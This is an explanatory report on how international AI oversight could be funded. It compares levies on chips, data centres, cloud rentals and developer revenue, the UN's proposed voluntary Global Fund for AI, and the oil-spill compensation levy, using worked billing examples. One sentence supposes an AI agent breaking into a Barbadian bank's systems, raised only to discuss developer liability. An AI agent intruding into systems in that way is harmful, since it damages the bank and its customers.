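# Levies on AI compute and AI company revenue to pay for international oversight

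## How international bodies are paid for, and where a charge on AI could fall

Governments usually pay for the international organizations they belong to from their own budgets. In a few fields, they have charged an industry or its customers instead. Companies that receive oil by sea finance the funds that compensate victims of tanker spills, and airline passengers in France and a few other countries help fund Unitaid, a global health agency, through a charge on their tickets. Such a charge is a levy, a compulsory payment on a defined activity or group of firms, with the proceeds set aside for a stated purpose.

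Researchers, politicians and company leaders have made many proposals for an international body to oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some would model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and others on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science. Many of these proposals include no way to fund the body. A levy on the AI industry could fund it, and could be charged on many things, including chips, electricity and revenue.

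How much such a body would cost depends on its job. In *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, Justin Curl (2024) reviewed the budgets of 20 existing international organizations and estimated an annual cost range for each function an AI body might have. Assessing the science, as the IPCC does, would cost $5–50 million. Political coordination and enforcing standards would cost $50–500 million each, and managing systemic risks and crises would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Joint research and sharing the benefits of AI between countries would cost $1–10 billion each.

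These figures are rough. The IPCC runs on $10 million a year partly because volunteer scientists write its reports, which come out once every five to seven years. Curl expects an AI counterpart to publish more often and to pay its experts. Even so, $500 million a year, the top of the range for enforcing standards, is small compared with what the industry takes in. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, put worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure (computing that customers rent over the internet, for AI and everything else) at $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $500 million is less than 0.1% of annual spending.

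### Dues, donations and fees

Assessed contributions are the dues a member state must pay under an agreed formula. The formula can follow the activity the organization deals with. The International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, charges each member according to the tonnage of its merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization charges according to a member's share of trade. An AI body could assess its members by the computing power in their territory. Governments would still have to pay the dues, though, and they often pay late. Members owed the United Nations about $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, against a 2026 budget of $3.45 billion, according to *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026), a study of the UN's finances. The UN's rules worsened the shortfall by requiring it to return unspent money to members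 even when they had never paid it in. Under a levy, companies would owe the money instead, whether or not their governments were pleased with the organization that year.

Voluntary contributions supply more than 75% of the World Health Organization's (WHO) budget, and supplied 95% of the International Organization for Migration's in 2024. Donors can stop giving at any time and can restrict how their money is used. Curl reports that some observers thought the WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus pandemic an emergency because it feared losing China's money. An AI body would probably face the same problem early, since a ruling that appeared to favour the United States would annoy China, and vice versa. Curl therefore argues that the body's core work should be able to survive losing every voluntary contribution. A levy comes closer to meeting that standard because payers have no right to withhold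 it, although they can and do lobby over the rate.

Finally, some international bodies charge fees for a particular service. The World Intellectual Property Organization, which runs the international system for filing patents, earns about 95% of its income from fees. The International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates satellite frequencies, earns 21% of its income from satellite filings, publications and similar services. A company that files no patents owes no filing fees, but a company subject to a levy must pay it without getting a specific service in return.

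The distinction is less clear when the service is compulsory. Curl suggests that states could require the leading AI companies to undergo and pay for audits by the international body. About 45 companies paying roughly $200,000 each would bring in $9 million a year, which Curl rounds up to $10 million. That would cover a modest scientific panel but only a small part of the budget of an inspectorate.

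### Two ways to set a levy

Suppose an oversight body needs $60 million next year, and three companies run a million AI chips between them: 500,000, 300,000 and 200,000. Under an apportioned levy the body starts from its budget and divides it in proportion to each payer's share of the levy base, which is whatever quantity the law charges (here, chips):

payment = budget × (payer's chips ÷ all chips)

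The companies owe $30 million, $18 million and $12 million, or $60 a chip. If all three double their fleets and the budget stays the same, the rate falls to $30 a chip and nobody's bill changes. If the smallest company relocates outside the scheme, the other two must cover its share, which raises their rate to $75 a chip. The body knows its income in advance, but the companies can't be sure what they will owe, and each has a reason to report a competitor that hides chips.

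A fixed-rate levy instead sets the rate first, and the body's income then varies with sales. If the levy were $50 per chip, the body would receive $50 million in a year when manufacturers sold a million chips. If sales then fell to 400,000, it would receive $20 million, though its inspectors' salaries would not have changed. Payers can plan around a known rate, but the organization has to cope with changes in its income.

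For a charge on AI, the larger problem could be raising too much money. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a fixed charge per unit of installed capacity that raised $50 million in its first year would raise about $165 million in the second and $545 million in the third. Lawmakers would have to keep cutting the rate, cap the proceeds or find other uses for the surplus.

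A levy could be charged per unit or as a percentage of value, a distinction Faivre and Cen (2026) draw in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible AI taxes. Revenue from a percentage levy would rise and fall with prices, so the same amount of computing would raise less money as computing became cheaper.

### Three ways to collect one

An international organization can bill payers directly. For example, the International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds bill any entity in a member state that receives more than 150,000 tons of the relevant oil in a calendar year, and the entity must pay. Direct billing suits a small number of large payers, but it still depends on governments to make the debt binding in national law.

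States can also collect the charge and pass the money on. They already have tax offices, auditors and courts, but they also have other uses for the money. France's levy on airline tickets raised around €370 million in 2023, and Franczak and Abrar report that €210 million of it went to Unitaid.

The remaining route is for an intermediary to add the charge to the customer's bill. Airlines do this for the ticket levy and then hand the proceeds to national authorities, so a single levy can use more than one route. For AI, the obvious intermediary is the cloud provider that rents out computing power, because it already measures what each customer uses.

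None of these arrangements determines who ultimately bears the cost of a charge, which economists call its incidence. A chip designer that owes a levy may raise its prices, the cloud provider that buys the chips may raise its rental rates, and chatbot subscribers may end up paying much of the cost even though the law doesn't mention them. The share of the charge that a payer recovers through higher prices is called the pass-through.

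### Along the AI supply chain

Developers train and run AI models on specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), in data centres that hold thousands of them. "Compute" usually means the processing power these chips provide. A charge could fall on the chips, the data centres, the rental contracts, the companies that make the models or the people who use them. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, gives the fullest list of options and sorts them into six groups.

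| Group | Number of taxes | Who pays | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 10 | Operators, owners, investors, cloud providers | Electricity tax, cloud computing tax |
| Chips | 2 | Data-centre operators, chip importers and exporters | Equipment tax, chip tariff or export fee |
| Data | 3 | Makers of AI models, platforms, data brokers | Data tax, surveillance data tax |
| AI companies and products | 10 | AI companies, business users | Revenue tax, token tax, windfall profits tax |
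| Automation | 4 | Employers | Robot tax, layoff tax |
| General tax reforms | 5 | Businesses, investors, wealthy individuals, heirs | Value-added tax, wealth tax |

Ramzanali wrote the list for American local, state and federal lawmakers, and many entries have aims besides revenue, such as discouraging layoffs or making data centres pay the costs they impose on their neighbours. The automation taxes and the general reforms fall on employers and investors across the whole economy, so they are an awkward way to fund one specialized agency. The other groups are aimed more closely at the industry the agency would oversee.

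The chain has the fewest companies at its start. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Belfield notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that many steps in the chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Epoch AI tracks six chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon.

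Chips are, in principle, easy to count. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that chips are physical objects with measurable specifications, and they discuss an international registry in which makers and resellers would record every transfer. The designer's home tax authority could collect a charge on sales, or customs officers could collect it at the border. But most designers do not disclose exact sales, and a charge on sales alone would miss the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. It would also apply only once in a chip's life and leave out every chip already installed. Because so few companies in so few countries are involved, one or two unwilling governments could make the scheme fail.

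Data centres could be charged every year. The charge could be based on installed chips, electricity or water, and utilities already meter the last two. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, according to Faivre and Cen. There would still be few payers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The host state would be the natural collector, perhaps through the utility. However, electricity is a crude base for an AI levy because the same building may also serve video streaming and payroll software, and the AI share is hard to separate.

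A levy collected by cloud providers would be charged on rentals, measured either in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) or in dollars. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of cloud infrastructure spending in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, so these three companies could collect most of the money by adding a line to their invoices. But some developers do not rent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as owning very little of the hardware they use, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory can use their parent companies' chips. A levy on rental invoices would therefore fall on OpenAI and Anthropic and largely spare two of their main rivals doing the same work. Faivre and Cen suggest charging internal use as well. That works only with a charge per unit, because a company using its own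 machines pays no rental price on which to charge a percentage.

A levy on AI developers would charge the companies whose models an oversight body would examine. Epoch AI's explorer covers five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI arm). Curl's wider count, of companies able to build their own general-purpose model, was 45 in 2024. Either group is small enough for an oversight body to bill each company directly.

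Profit would be a poor base for a levy for now, because Ramzanali reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the SpaceX arm) are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Revenue is easier to find in company accounts, although Google and Meta would have to separate AI income from advertising income. A levy could also be based on the amount of computation used in training. Any of these options would require a legal definition of "developer". Faivre and Cen doubt that one would remain workable for long, because it is unclear whether a firm that adapts someone else's model should count, and companies would restructure around any threshold the law set.

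Who pays depends a good deal on whether a levy charges developers or compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. So a levy on all AI compute would raise more than three-quarters of its money from other users, including many that an oversight body might never need to inspect.

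Sellers would have to collect any charge on customers, who are too numerous to bill directly. OpenAI alone serves around one billion people. Sellers mostly charge business customers by the token, a small unit of text or other data that a model reads or produces, and a token tax would be a surcharge on that bill. Governments have had trouble defining what they would count. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asked, "How do you actually identify one token in a digital world". The same sentence breaks into different numbers of tokens depending on the model and the language. Because of this, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), who favour a token tax in *Position*, would set it as a percentage of the price, with rates that vary between families of models, and have cloud providers check the count.

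Charging a percentage of revenue settles the question of what unit to charge for, but it doesn't cover the period before the first sale. A company could spend months training a model that inspectors would want to see and owe nothing until a customer paid to use it.

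## Proposals to fund international AI bodies from technology companies

The most detailed plan to raise money from technology companies for an international AI body is the Global Fund for AI proposed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres. The fund would help poorer countries acquire computing power, data and skills, but would not inspect AI developers or test their models. Company contributions would be voluntary, so the plan is not a levy, although Guterres cites existing levies as an inspiration.

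Proposals to charge the industry for oversight itself are much less detailed. Curl's audit fee proposal includes a figure, about $10 million a year, but most plans for an international AI inspectorate do not say where its money would come from.

### The Global Fund for AI

The fund was first proposed by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts that advised Guterres. In September 2024, its report *Governing AI for Humanity* recommended a fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", so that every country would have at least a basic ability to use and adapt AI. GZERO Media reported at the time that the fund would collect donations from public and private groups. That same month, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology, and asked Guterres to suggest ways of paying for this kind of help.

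Guterres responded in July 2025 with the United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966). It sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". Countries in the lowest tier have unreliable electricity and internet connections, little computing power and few trained people. Private investors see too little return there to fill the gap. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

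A fund of $1–3 billion could lift a group of these countries by one tier over two to four years. It would pay for training, shared computing, local data and the adaptation of existing models. Its work closest to oversight would be teaching legislators and regulators enough about AI to regulate it sensibly. Donors, UN agencies and representatives of the recipient countries would sit on its steering committee, and independent panels would assess the projects.

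Governments and philanthropies would provide the core funding. Guterres listed several possible additions, including donations from cryptocurrency exchanges and bonds that donor governments would repay later. The one aimed at the technology industry is a "voluntary digital infrastructure transaction contribution", in which a consortium of major platforms would donate a small percentage, for example 0.01–0.05%, of the value of "relevant technology transactions".

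Guterres made the contribution voluntary because member states had requested that. Their request, reproduced in the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, covers only "innovative voluntary financing options". The General Assembly also cannot tax companies, though it can set member states' dues. A compulsory charge would therefore need national laws and probably a treaty, while a consortium could start donating without a vote in any parliament.

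Company money is attractive because UN members are behind on their dues. They owed $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, equal to about 45% of the organization's 2026 budget, which makes it hard for the UN to ask them for more. Guterres cited the airline ticket charge behind Unitaid, which had raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, as a model of how much small payments can raise. But governments impose that charge by law, and it still took almost two decades to raise less than the AI fund's upper target.

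### What 0.01–0.05% would raise

Guterres did not define "relevant technology transactions" or estimate how much the contribution would raise. The phrase could cover cloud contracts, advertising, app purchases and online shopping, or only sales of AI services. How to value a transaction is also unclear. If a marketplace sells a $100 pair of shoes for another merchant and keeps a $15 commission, it would donate five cents at 0.05% of the full price, but less than one cent at 0.05% of the commission. Computing that a company uses for its own products might not count, since nobody buys it. The members of the consortium would presumably settle these questions themselves, and each would save money by reading the phrase narrowly.

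Raising $3 billion at a rate of 0.05% would require $6 trillion in transactions ($3 billion ÷ 0.0005).

| Amount sought | Transactions needed at 0.01% | Transactions needed at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 trillion | $2 trillion |
| $3 billion | $30 trillion | $6 trillion |

Companies could spread their payments over the life of the fund. Raising $3 billion over four years would take $1.5 trillion of transactions a year at the higher rate of 0.05%, or $7.5 trillion at the lower rate of 0.01%. Customers were spending about $670 billion a year on cloud infrastructure at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. If every cloud provider joined, their payments would come to about $336 million a year at the higher rate and about $67 million at the lower one. Even at the higher rate, payments from cloud computing alone would take about nine years to reach $3 billion.

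The sum looks more manageable if companies contribute only a minority of it, as Guterres intended. If governments and foundations gave $2 billion, the platforms would have to raise $1 billion. Raising that over four years at 0.05% would require $500 billion of transactions a year, which the cloud industry could cover if nearly all of it took part. At 0.01%, it would require $2.5 trillion a year, so the consortium would have to include online shopping, advertising or payments, and much of the money would come from business that has little to do with AI.

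### Still a proposal

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set the target at $3 billion, the top of his range. He said this was less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company, as quoted in UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). That is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion, and he was not proposing that any company pay 1%. At the 2025 report's highest rate, a company with $300 billion in revenue would pay at most $150 million a year, if all of its revenue counted as relevant transactions. Raising $3 billion in one year would take 20 companies of that size.

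On 6 July 2026, at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva, Guterres said that he would "shortly submit" recommendations for the fund to the General Assembly. In the speech, published by the United Nations as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he compared the request with private investment in AI infrastructure, which had approached half a trillion dollars the year before. He called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison. He repeated the promise in Shanghai eleven days later, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). He had first given the Assembly his financing options a year earlier.

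The fund was still a proposal on 23 November, when Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story, describes it as something Guterres "has proposed". There is no sign that any company has paid into the fund, or that it has an account to receive payments. The summit produced an appeal to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also suggested regional pools of shared GPUs, which governments, businesses and philanthropies would provide together, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the fund will probably depend on whether his successor wants it.

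Large funding announcements in this field often have no money committed to them. In early 2025, African governments and their partners resolved at a summit to create a $60 billion AI fund for the continent. Guterres warned in the 2025 United Nations report that several recent AI funding announcements had not clearly identified a source for the money.

### Companies that can stop paying

A company that pays voluntarily can stop when its profits fall, its management changes or it dislikes something the fund does. Curl argued against relying on voluntary contributions from governments, and his argument applies at least as well to companies. The Cali Fund, which asks companies that profit from genetic data to contribute voluntarily, is a direct test of how reliable such funding is.

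Guterres replies that companies have little reason to leave. In the 2025 report he described the cost as "virtually imperceptible to customers or shareholders" and argued that countries with better AI infrastructure would become new markets. In New Delhi he said that the businesses building AI would benefit too. The fund's design also limits the damage if a company leaves, because governments and philanthropies would supply the core money and the fund would close once it had met its goals.

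This is a reasonable answer for a temporary aid programme, but it leaves a free-rider problem. A new market in Malawi, for example, would be open to every cloud provider, whether or not it had donated, so each company would do best if its competitors paid and it did not. Keeping the payment small doesn't help much either, because a company that barely notices paying has little to lose by stopping.

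The reply is much weaker for an inspectorate. A developer gains from a larger market for AI, but it may lose a great deal if an inspector finds its newest model unsafe. If the developer also funds the inspector voluntarily, it can threaten to withdraw its money before the finding is published. Curl cites some safeguards that the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas proposed for donations to international organizations. An organization could require a minimum number of donors for each project, cap each donor's share and decide in advance which conditions donors may attach. These rules would limit a single company's influence, but they would not help if several large developers objected to the same safety standard and withdrew together.

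Governments could also deter companies from leaving by restricting their access to markets. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to gain access to markets. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Macron was talking about safety principles and did not mention money. If governments also required a payment for market access, only companies willing to give up those markets could refuse, so the payment would be close to a levy.

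### Paying for inspection

Curl's audit fee would be compulsory, because national laws would require the audits. He based the price of about $200,000 per company on a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that an AI audit can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. To show that companies could afford it, he noted that publicly traded firms spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting rules of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

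The $9 million a year from 45 companies would be a small budget for an international body. Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had a budget of about $132 million when Curl wrote in 2024, and it served one country. The international body would also have to spend some or all of the $9 million on the audits. Curl intended the fees to supplement members' dues.

The fee could be much higher. If each of the 45 companies paid the international body as much as a listed firm spends on complying with Sarbanes-Oxley, the total would be $99 million, which is within Curl's range of $50–500 million for enforcing standards. To raise $500 million, each company would have to pay about $11 million. That might be a minor expense for Google but a serious one for a start-up with a single model, so fees on this scale would probably have to vary with a company's size or computing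 power. The fee would then begin to resemble an apportioned levy on developers.

Other plans for an "IAEA for AI" give less detail about funding. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders called for an authority like the IAEA that could inspect the most powerful systems and require audits, but they didn't discuss who would pay for it. The UN's advisory body recommended the fund for poorer countries in its 2024 report, but raised an international AI agency only as a question. Some proposals for international AI organizations call for total budgets of more than $100 billion, according to Curl. None of the plans described here proposes a levy on chips, compute or developers to fund the agency. An agency funded like the IAEA would still face the UN's difficulty with late payers, because the IAEA relies on dues and donations from its member states.

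The latest UN proposal on oversight also lacks a funding mechanism. In Bridgetown, Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", which would include independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, but the elements he listed do not include a way to pay the evaluators. Three days earlier, his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had described the framework as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions, not as a treaty or regulation, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). A non-binding framework could recommend that countries charge developers but could not require developers to pay.

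According to allAfrica, Mottley agreed that if an AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank's systems, the agent's developer should pay. That payment would compensate the bank for the damage but would not fund inspections that might prevent it.

The UN already has to pay for two AI bodies it has set up, a 40-member scientific panel and an annual meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue. The 2025 annual report of the Digital Cooperation Fund (2026), a UN fund that relies on partner organizations, lists support for both among the fund's plans for 2026. Neither body inspects companies, and the UN relies partly on donors even for this modest work.

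A compulsory charge for inspection would need the cooperation of the countries where the payers are based, above all the United States. The five leading developers that Epoch AI tracks all belong to American companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Security Council meeting on AI risk in September 2026 that talks between countries on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Curl expected such resistance. He thought politics was a larger barrier than money for a body that enforces standards, because the few countries that control the AI hardware supply chain can set rules with their allies and have little reason to give that power to anyone else.

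Other governments could still charge American companies for access to their markets. They would have to decide how much of a developer's business to count toward the charge, and be prepared for the developer or the US government to retaliate.

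## The oil levy that pays for tanker spills

The charge on oil receivers that finances the IOPC Funds is the closest existing model for an international levy on AI companies. The Funds have compensated victims of tanker spills since 1978, and by the end of 2025 they had paid out £823 million, according to their *2025 Annual Report*.

### From the Torrey Canyon to the 1992 Fund

In March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall and spilled about 120,000 tonnes of crude oil, which polluted beaches in Britain and France. The ship flew the Liberian flag, and neither government had an easy way to make its owner pay. Britain eventually had a sister ship arrested in Singapore, and the owner later settled with the two governments for £3 million.

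Governments wrote two treaties in response. The 1969 Civil Liability Convention makes a tanker's owner pay for pollution damage even if the owner was not at fault, and requires insurance to cover it. In return, it caps the owner's liability. The 1971 Fund Convention made oil receivers pay for damage above the cap, on the reasoning that they also profited from the trade. New versions of both treaties, agreed in 1992, created the present 1992 Fund, which has 123 member states. Thirty-four of them have also joined a Supplementary Fund, which was established in 2005 for the largest disasters and has not yet had to pay a claim.

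The treaties set these limits in special drawing rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit worth about £1. For the largest tankers, the owner's insurer pays up to about 90 million SDR. The 1992 Fund can bring the total to 203 million, and the Supplementary Fund to 750 million. The owner of a small tanker owes at most 4.5 million SDR, so oil receivers can end up paying for most of the damage.

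### Calculating the bill

Each year, every member state must give the 1992 Fund the name and address of anyone in its territory who received more than 150,000 tonnes of crude and heavy fuel oil by sea, and say how much they received. The rule covers private companies, state-owned companies and government bodies. Oil counts wherever it came from, even if it was shipped between two ports in the same country.

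Some rules make the levy harder to avoid. If a company unloads oil in a non-member country and moves it overland into a member state, the oil still counts. The treaty also adds together the oil that companies under common control receive in a country, so a large importer can't avoid the levy by splitting into subsidiaries that each stay below the threshold. Ship-to-ship transfers do not count.

The Fund's Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, then sets the total to raise. To apportion the levy, the Fund divides that total by the tonnes of oil received in all member states, and each company pays the resulting rate on every tonne it received.

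In November 2025, the Assembly set a levy of £8 million for the General Fund, which covers running costs and smaller claims. Receivers in member states had taken in 1,445,223,684 tonnes of oil in 2024, so the rate was £0.0055355 a tonne. A company that received 10 million tonnes owed about £55,355. The charge applies to all of a company's oil once it passes 150,000 tonnes, so a company just over that threshold owed about £830.

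The Fund's director invoices the companies directly, and they had until 1 March 2026 to pay. A government owes nothing unless it has volunteered to pay on its companies' behalf, according to the IOPC Funds' paper on contributions. But it must make sure under its own law that the companies pay. Late payers owe interest at two percentage points above the base rate of London banks.

The system is cheap to run. The joint secretariat's budget for 2026 is £5.9 million, according to the IOPC Funds' *Record of Decisions of the November 2025 Sessions* (2025). The General Fund also pays the first 4 million SDR of compensation and related costs for each spill, and keeps a reserve. Its levy varies with its expected spending. The Assembly raised £13 million for 2024, but nothing for 1999, 2005, 2009 or 2020.

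### How one spill changes the bill

When a spill costs the 1992 Fund more than 4 million SDR, the Assembly sets up a separate Major Claims Fund for it. Companies contribute according to the oil they received in the year before the spill, so they can't reduce their share by receiving less afterwards. The Assembly can levy money in stages as the claims come in.

Companies were paying for three such spills in March 2026, on top of the General Fund. A company that received 10 million tonnes in each of the relevant years would have owed the following:

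| Levy due by 1 March 2026 | Year of oil charged | Total levy | Bill for 10 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Fund | 2024 | £8 million | £55,355 |
| Bow Jubail (Netherlands, 2018) | 2017 | £6.5 million | £42,006 |
| Princess Empress (Philippines, 2023) | 2022 | £5 million | £34,586 |
| Marine Honour (Singapore, 2024) | 2023 | £15 million | £104,126 |
| Total | | £34.5 million | £236,073 |

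The contributions paper gives two figures for the Bow Jubail levy, £6.5 million and £10 million. Only £6.5 million fits the rate per tonne, and the Assembly approved that amount.

The whole bill is about 2.4 pence a tonne, for a product that sells for hundreds of pounds a tonne. But a single large spill can raise it sharply. The Prestige sank off Spain in November 2002, and in March 2004 companies had to pay £75 million towards the claims. A company that received 10 million tonnes would have owed about £552,000, more than ten times its General Fund bill of about £53,000 due on the same day. Some companies got part of this back at once, because the Fund was also refunding £37.7 million left over from the 1997 Nakhodka spill.

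The Hebei Spirit spill off South Korea in December 2007 cost even more. The Fund collected £131.5 million for it in three instalments between 2008 and 2012, or about £862,000 from a company that received 10 million tonnes of oil. It returned £7.3 million in 2023. Companies always get back whatever is left once the Fund has settled all the claims. The Fund refunded £51.2 million of the £118 million it had raised for the Erika, which sank off France in 1999.

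An AI oversight body could copy this division. A regular levy would pay for its staff and routine inspections, and a special levy could pay for investigating a serious incident. Any money left over from the special levy would go back to the companies. The body would then not need to hold a large reserve for emergencies that might never happen.

### Missing reports and unpaid bills

The Fund relies on governments' oil reports to determine whom to bill, but 30 member states had reports missing at the end of 2025, according to the IOPC Funds' *Unreported Contributing Oil* (2026). The Dominican Republic has not filed a report since it joined in 2000, and its missing reports cover 26 years. Syria's cover 16 years and Albania's 12.

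Most of these countries import little oil. By October 2025, the Fund had received 95 of the 124 reports due for 2024, and they covered an estimated 97% of the oil it expected, according to the IOPC Funds' *Submission of Oil Reports* (2025). The Fund therefore loses little, though the Assembly has complained that the loss overburdens the companies that do pay.

The main penalty comes from Resolution 12, which the Assembly adopted in 2016. If a state is missing two or more oil reports, or one of its companies has owed money for at least two years, the Fund still assesses that government's claims after a spill but does not pay them until the state has fixed the problem. The rule does not affect private victims such as fishermen and hotel owners. It applied to 15 states at the end of February 2026, according to the IOPC Funds' *Report on the Applicability of 1992 Fund Resolution No12* (2026).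 Another 21 states were behind, but not by enough to lose compensation. None of these 36 states could sit on the Fund's Executive Committee or nominate anyone to its Audit Body.

A government that doesn't expect a spill has little to fear from Resolution 12, so in 2023 the Assembly passed Resolution 13, which lets the director estimate how much oil a country received and send invoices on that basis. The director began with eight states whose reports were more than five years late. Albania and Bahrain appeared to have received no oil that counted toward the levy. The director sent the other six (the Dominican Republic, Syria, Saint Lucia, Djibouti, Guinea and Panama) estimates in October 2024 and invoices in March 2025.

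Only Panama responded by filing its reports. The reports showed on average half as much oil as the Fund had estimated for 2016–2022, according to the IOPC Funds' *Mesures visant à encourager la soumission des rapports sur les hydrocarbures* (2025). The two sides thought the estimates might have included ship-to-ship transfers, coastal shipments and oil going to small companies. The Fund then cancelled its estimated invoice and billed Panama's companies for the reported amounts. The threat of an estimated bill may also have helped persuade Senegal, which filed six years of reports while the director was preparing a second round.

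The other five states filed no reports, and in October 2025 they still had not paid their invoices. These totalled £769,848, including £402,794 for the Dominican Republic, according to the IOPC Funds' *Rapport sur les contributions* (2025). Estimated invoices have therefore led at least one government to report, but no government that refused to report had paid by that date.

Companies that receive an ordinary invoice nearly always pay it. The 1992 Fund had levied about £745 million by October 2025, and £3.1 million of that, or 0.42%, was outstanding. That percentage appears to leave out the estimated invoices, but adding them would raise it only to about 0.5%. One company in Iran and one in Venezuela together owed roughly three-quarters of the £3.1 million. The Iranian company tried to pay in May 2023, but banking sanctions blocked the transfer.

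False reports can be harder to deal with than missing ones. In 2017 the Assembly wrote off £826,497 in contributions and interest from two Russian companies because of errors in the oil reports. Under the treaty, a state that fails in its duty to report must cover the Fund's losses. Russia argued that this rule did not apply because it had submitted reports, even though they were inaccurate. An AI levy would need a clearer rule on inaccurate reports, since a government could protect its companies by undercounting their chips.

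### The countries outside

The United States attends the Funds' meetings as an observer but has never joined. American negotiators helped draft a 1984 revision of the treaties, which raised the limits on compensation partly to persuade the United States to join. Many lawmakers still objected that the treaties would override state laws, some of which put no limit on what a polluter could owe. In March 1989, the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. It set higher liability limits for shipowners, let states keep their own laws, and relied on an American fund, the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, to cover damage the polluter did not pay for.

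Congress has financed that fund largely through a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, whereas the international levy divides a total among those who pay it. The American decision also ended the 1984 revision, which needed more oil-importing countries than were willing to ratify it. The 1992 version required less imported oil to be covered before it took effect, so that it could start without the United States.

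China is also largely outside the international fund, because the 1992 Fund Convention applies to Hong Kong but not the mainland. Mainland China set up a domestic fund in 2012, which also charges companies that receive oil by sea. As one of the world's largest oil importers, China would probably be among the biggest contributors if it joined fully. Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia are observers too.

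The oil levy works without these countries partly because no member dominates it. Indian companies pay the largest share, about 17%. If India left, the rate for everyone else would rise by about a fifth. In 2025 India proposed a conference to revise the convention, but it withdrew the proposal on the opening day of the November meeting and asked the Assembly to consider it at a later session.

### Dividing an AI budget the same way

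Suppose an AI oversight body needed $100 million a year, which is within Curl's range for enforcing standards. It could ask governments to report the AI compute in their territory, then bill the owners. It would first have to set the threshold above which owners pay. The oil levy's threshold of 150,000 tonnes is about 0.01% of all the oil that counts toward the levy. Epoch AI put the world's AI compute at about 16 million H100 equivalents, and the same share of that would be about 1,700. A threshold that low would include small cloud companies and some national laboratories. The body could set it much higher, at 100,000 for example, and still bill the companies that own most of the chips.

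If governments could agree on how to count different kinds of chips, and the owners above the threshold had a total of 12 million H100 equivalents, raising $100 million a year would cost them $8.33 per H100 equivalent. Nvidia's H100 has sold for roughly $25,000, so the annual charge would be about 0.03% of the purchase price.

The main difficulty is that most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Oil receivers owe money for oil that arrives in a member state, whatever the company's nationality. An AI levy built on the same rule would charge only for chips installed in member states. The table below assumes that three companies own the 12 million H100 equivalents and that three-quarters of this compute is in the United States.

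| Company | In the US | Elsewhere | Bill if every country joins | Bill if the US stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 million | 1.5 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| B | 4.5 million | 0.5 million | $41.7 million | $16.7 million |
| C | None | 1 million | $8.3 million | $33.3 million |
| Total | 9 million | 3 million | $100 million | $100 million |

The body still raises its $100 million without the United States, but the rate rises from $8.33 to $33.33. Company A pays the same as before, because it owns half the chips both worldwide and outside the United States. Company B saves $25 million because most of its chips are in the United States. Company C, which might be a European or Asian cloud provider, pays four times as much. Its government would have a strong reason to leave too, which would raise the rate again for those that remained.

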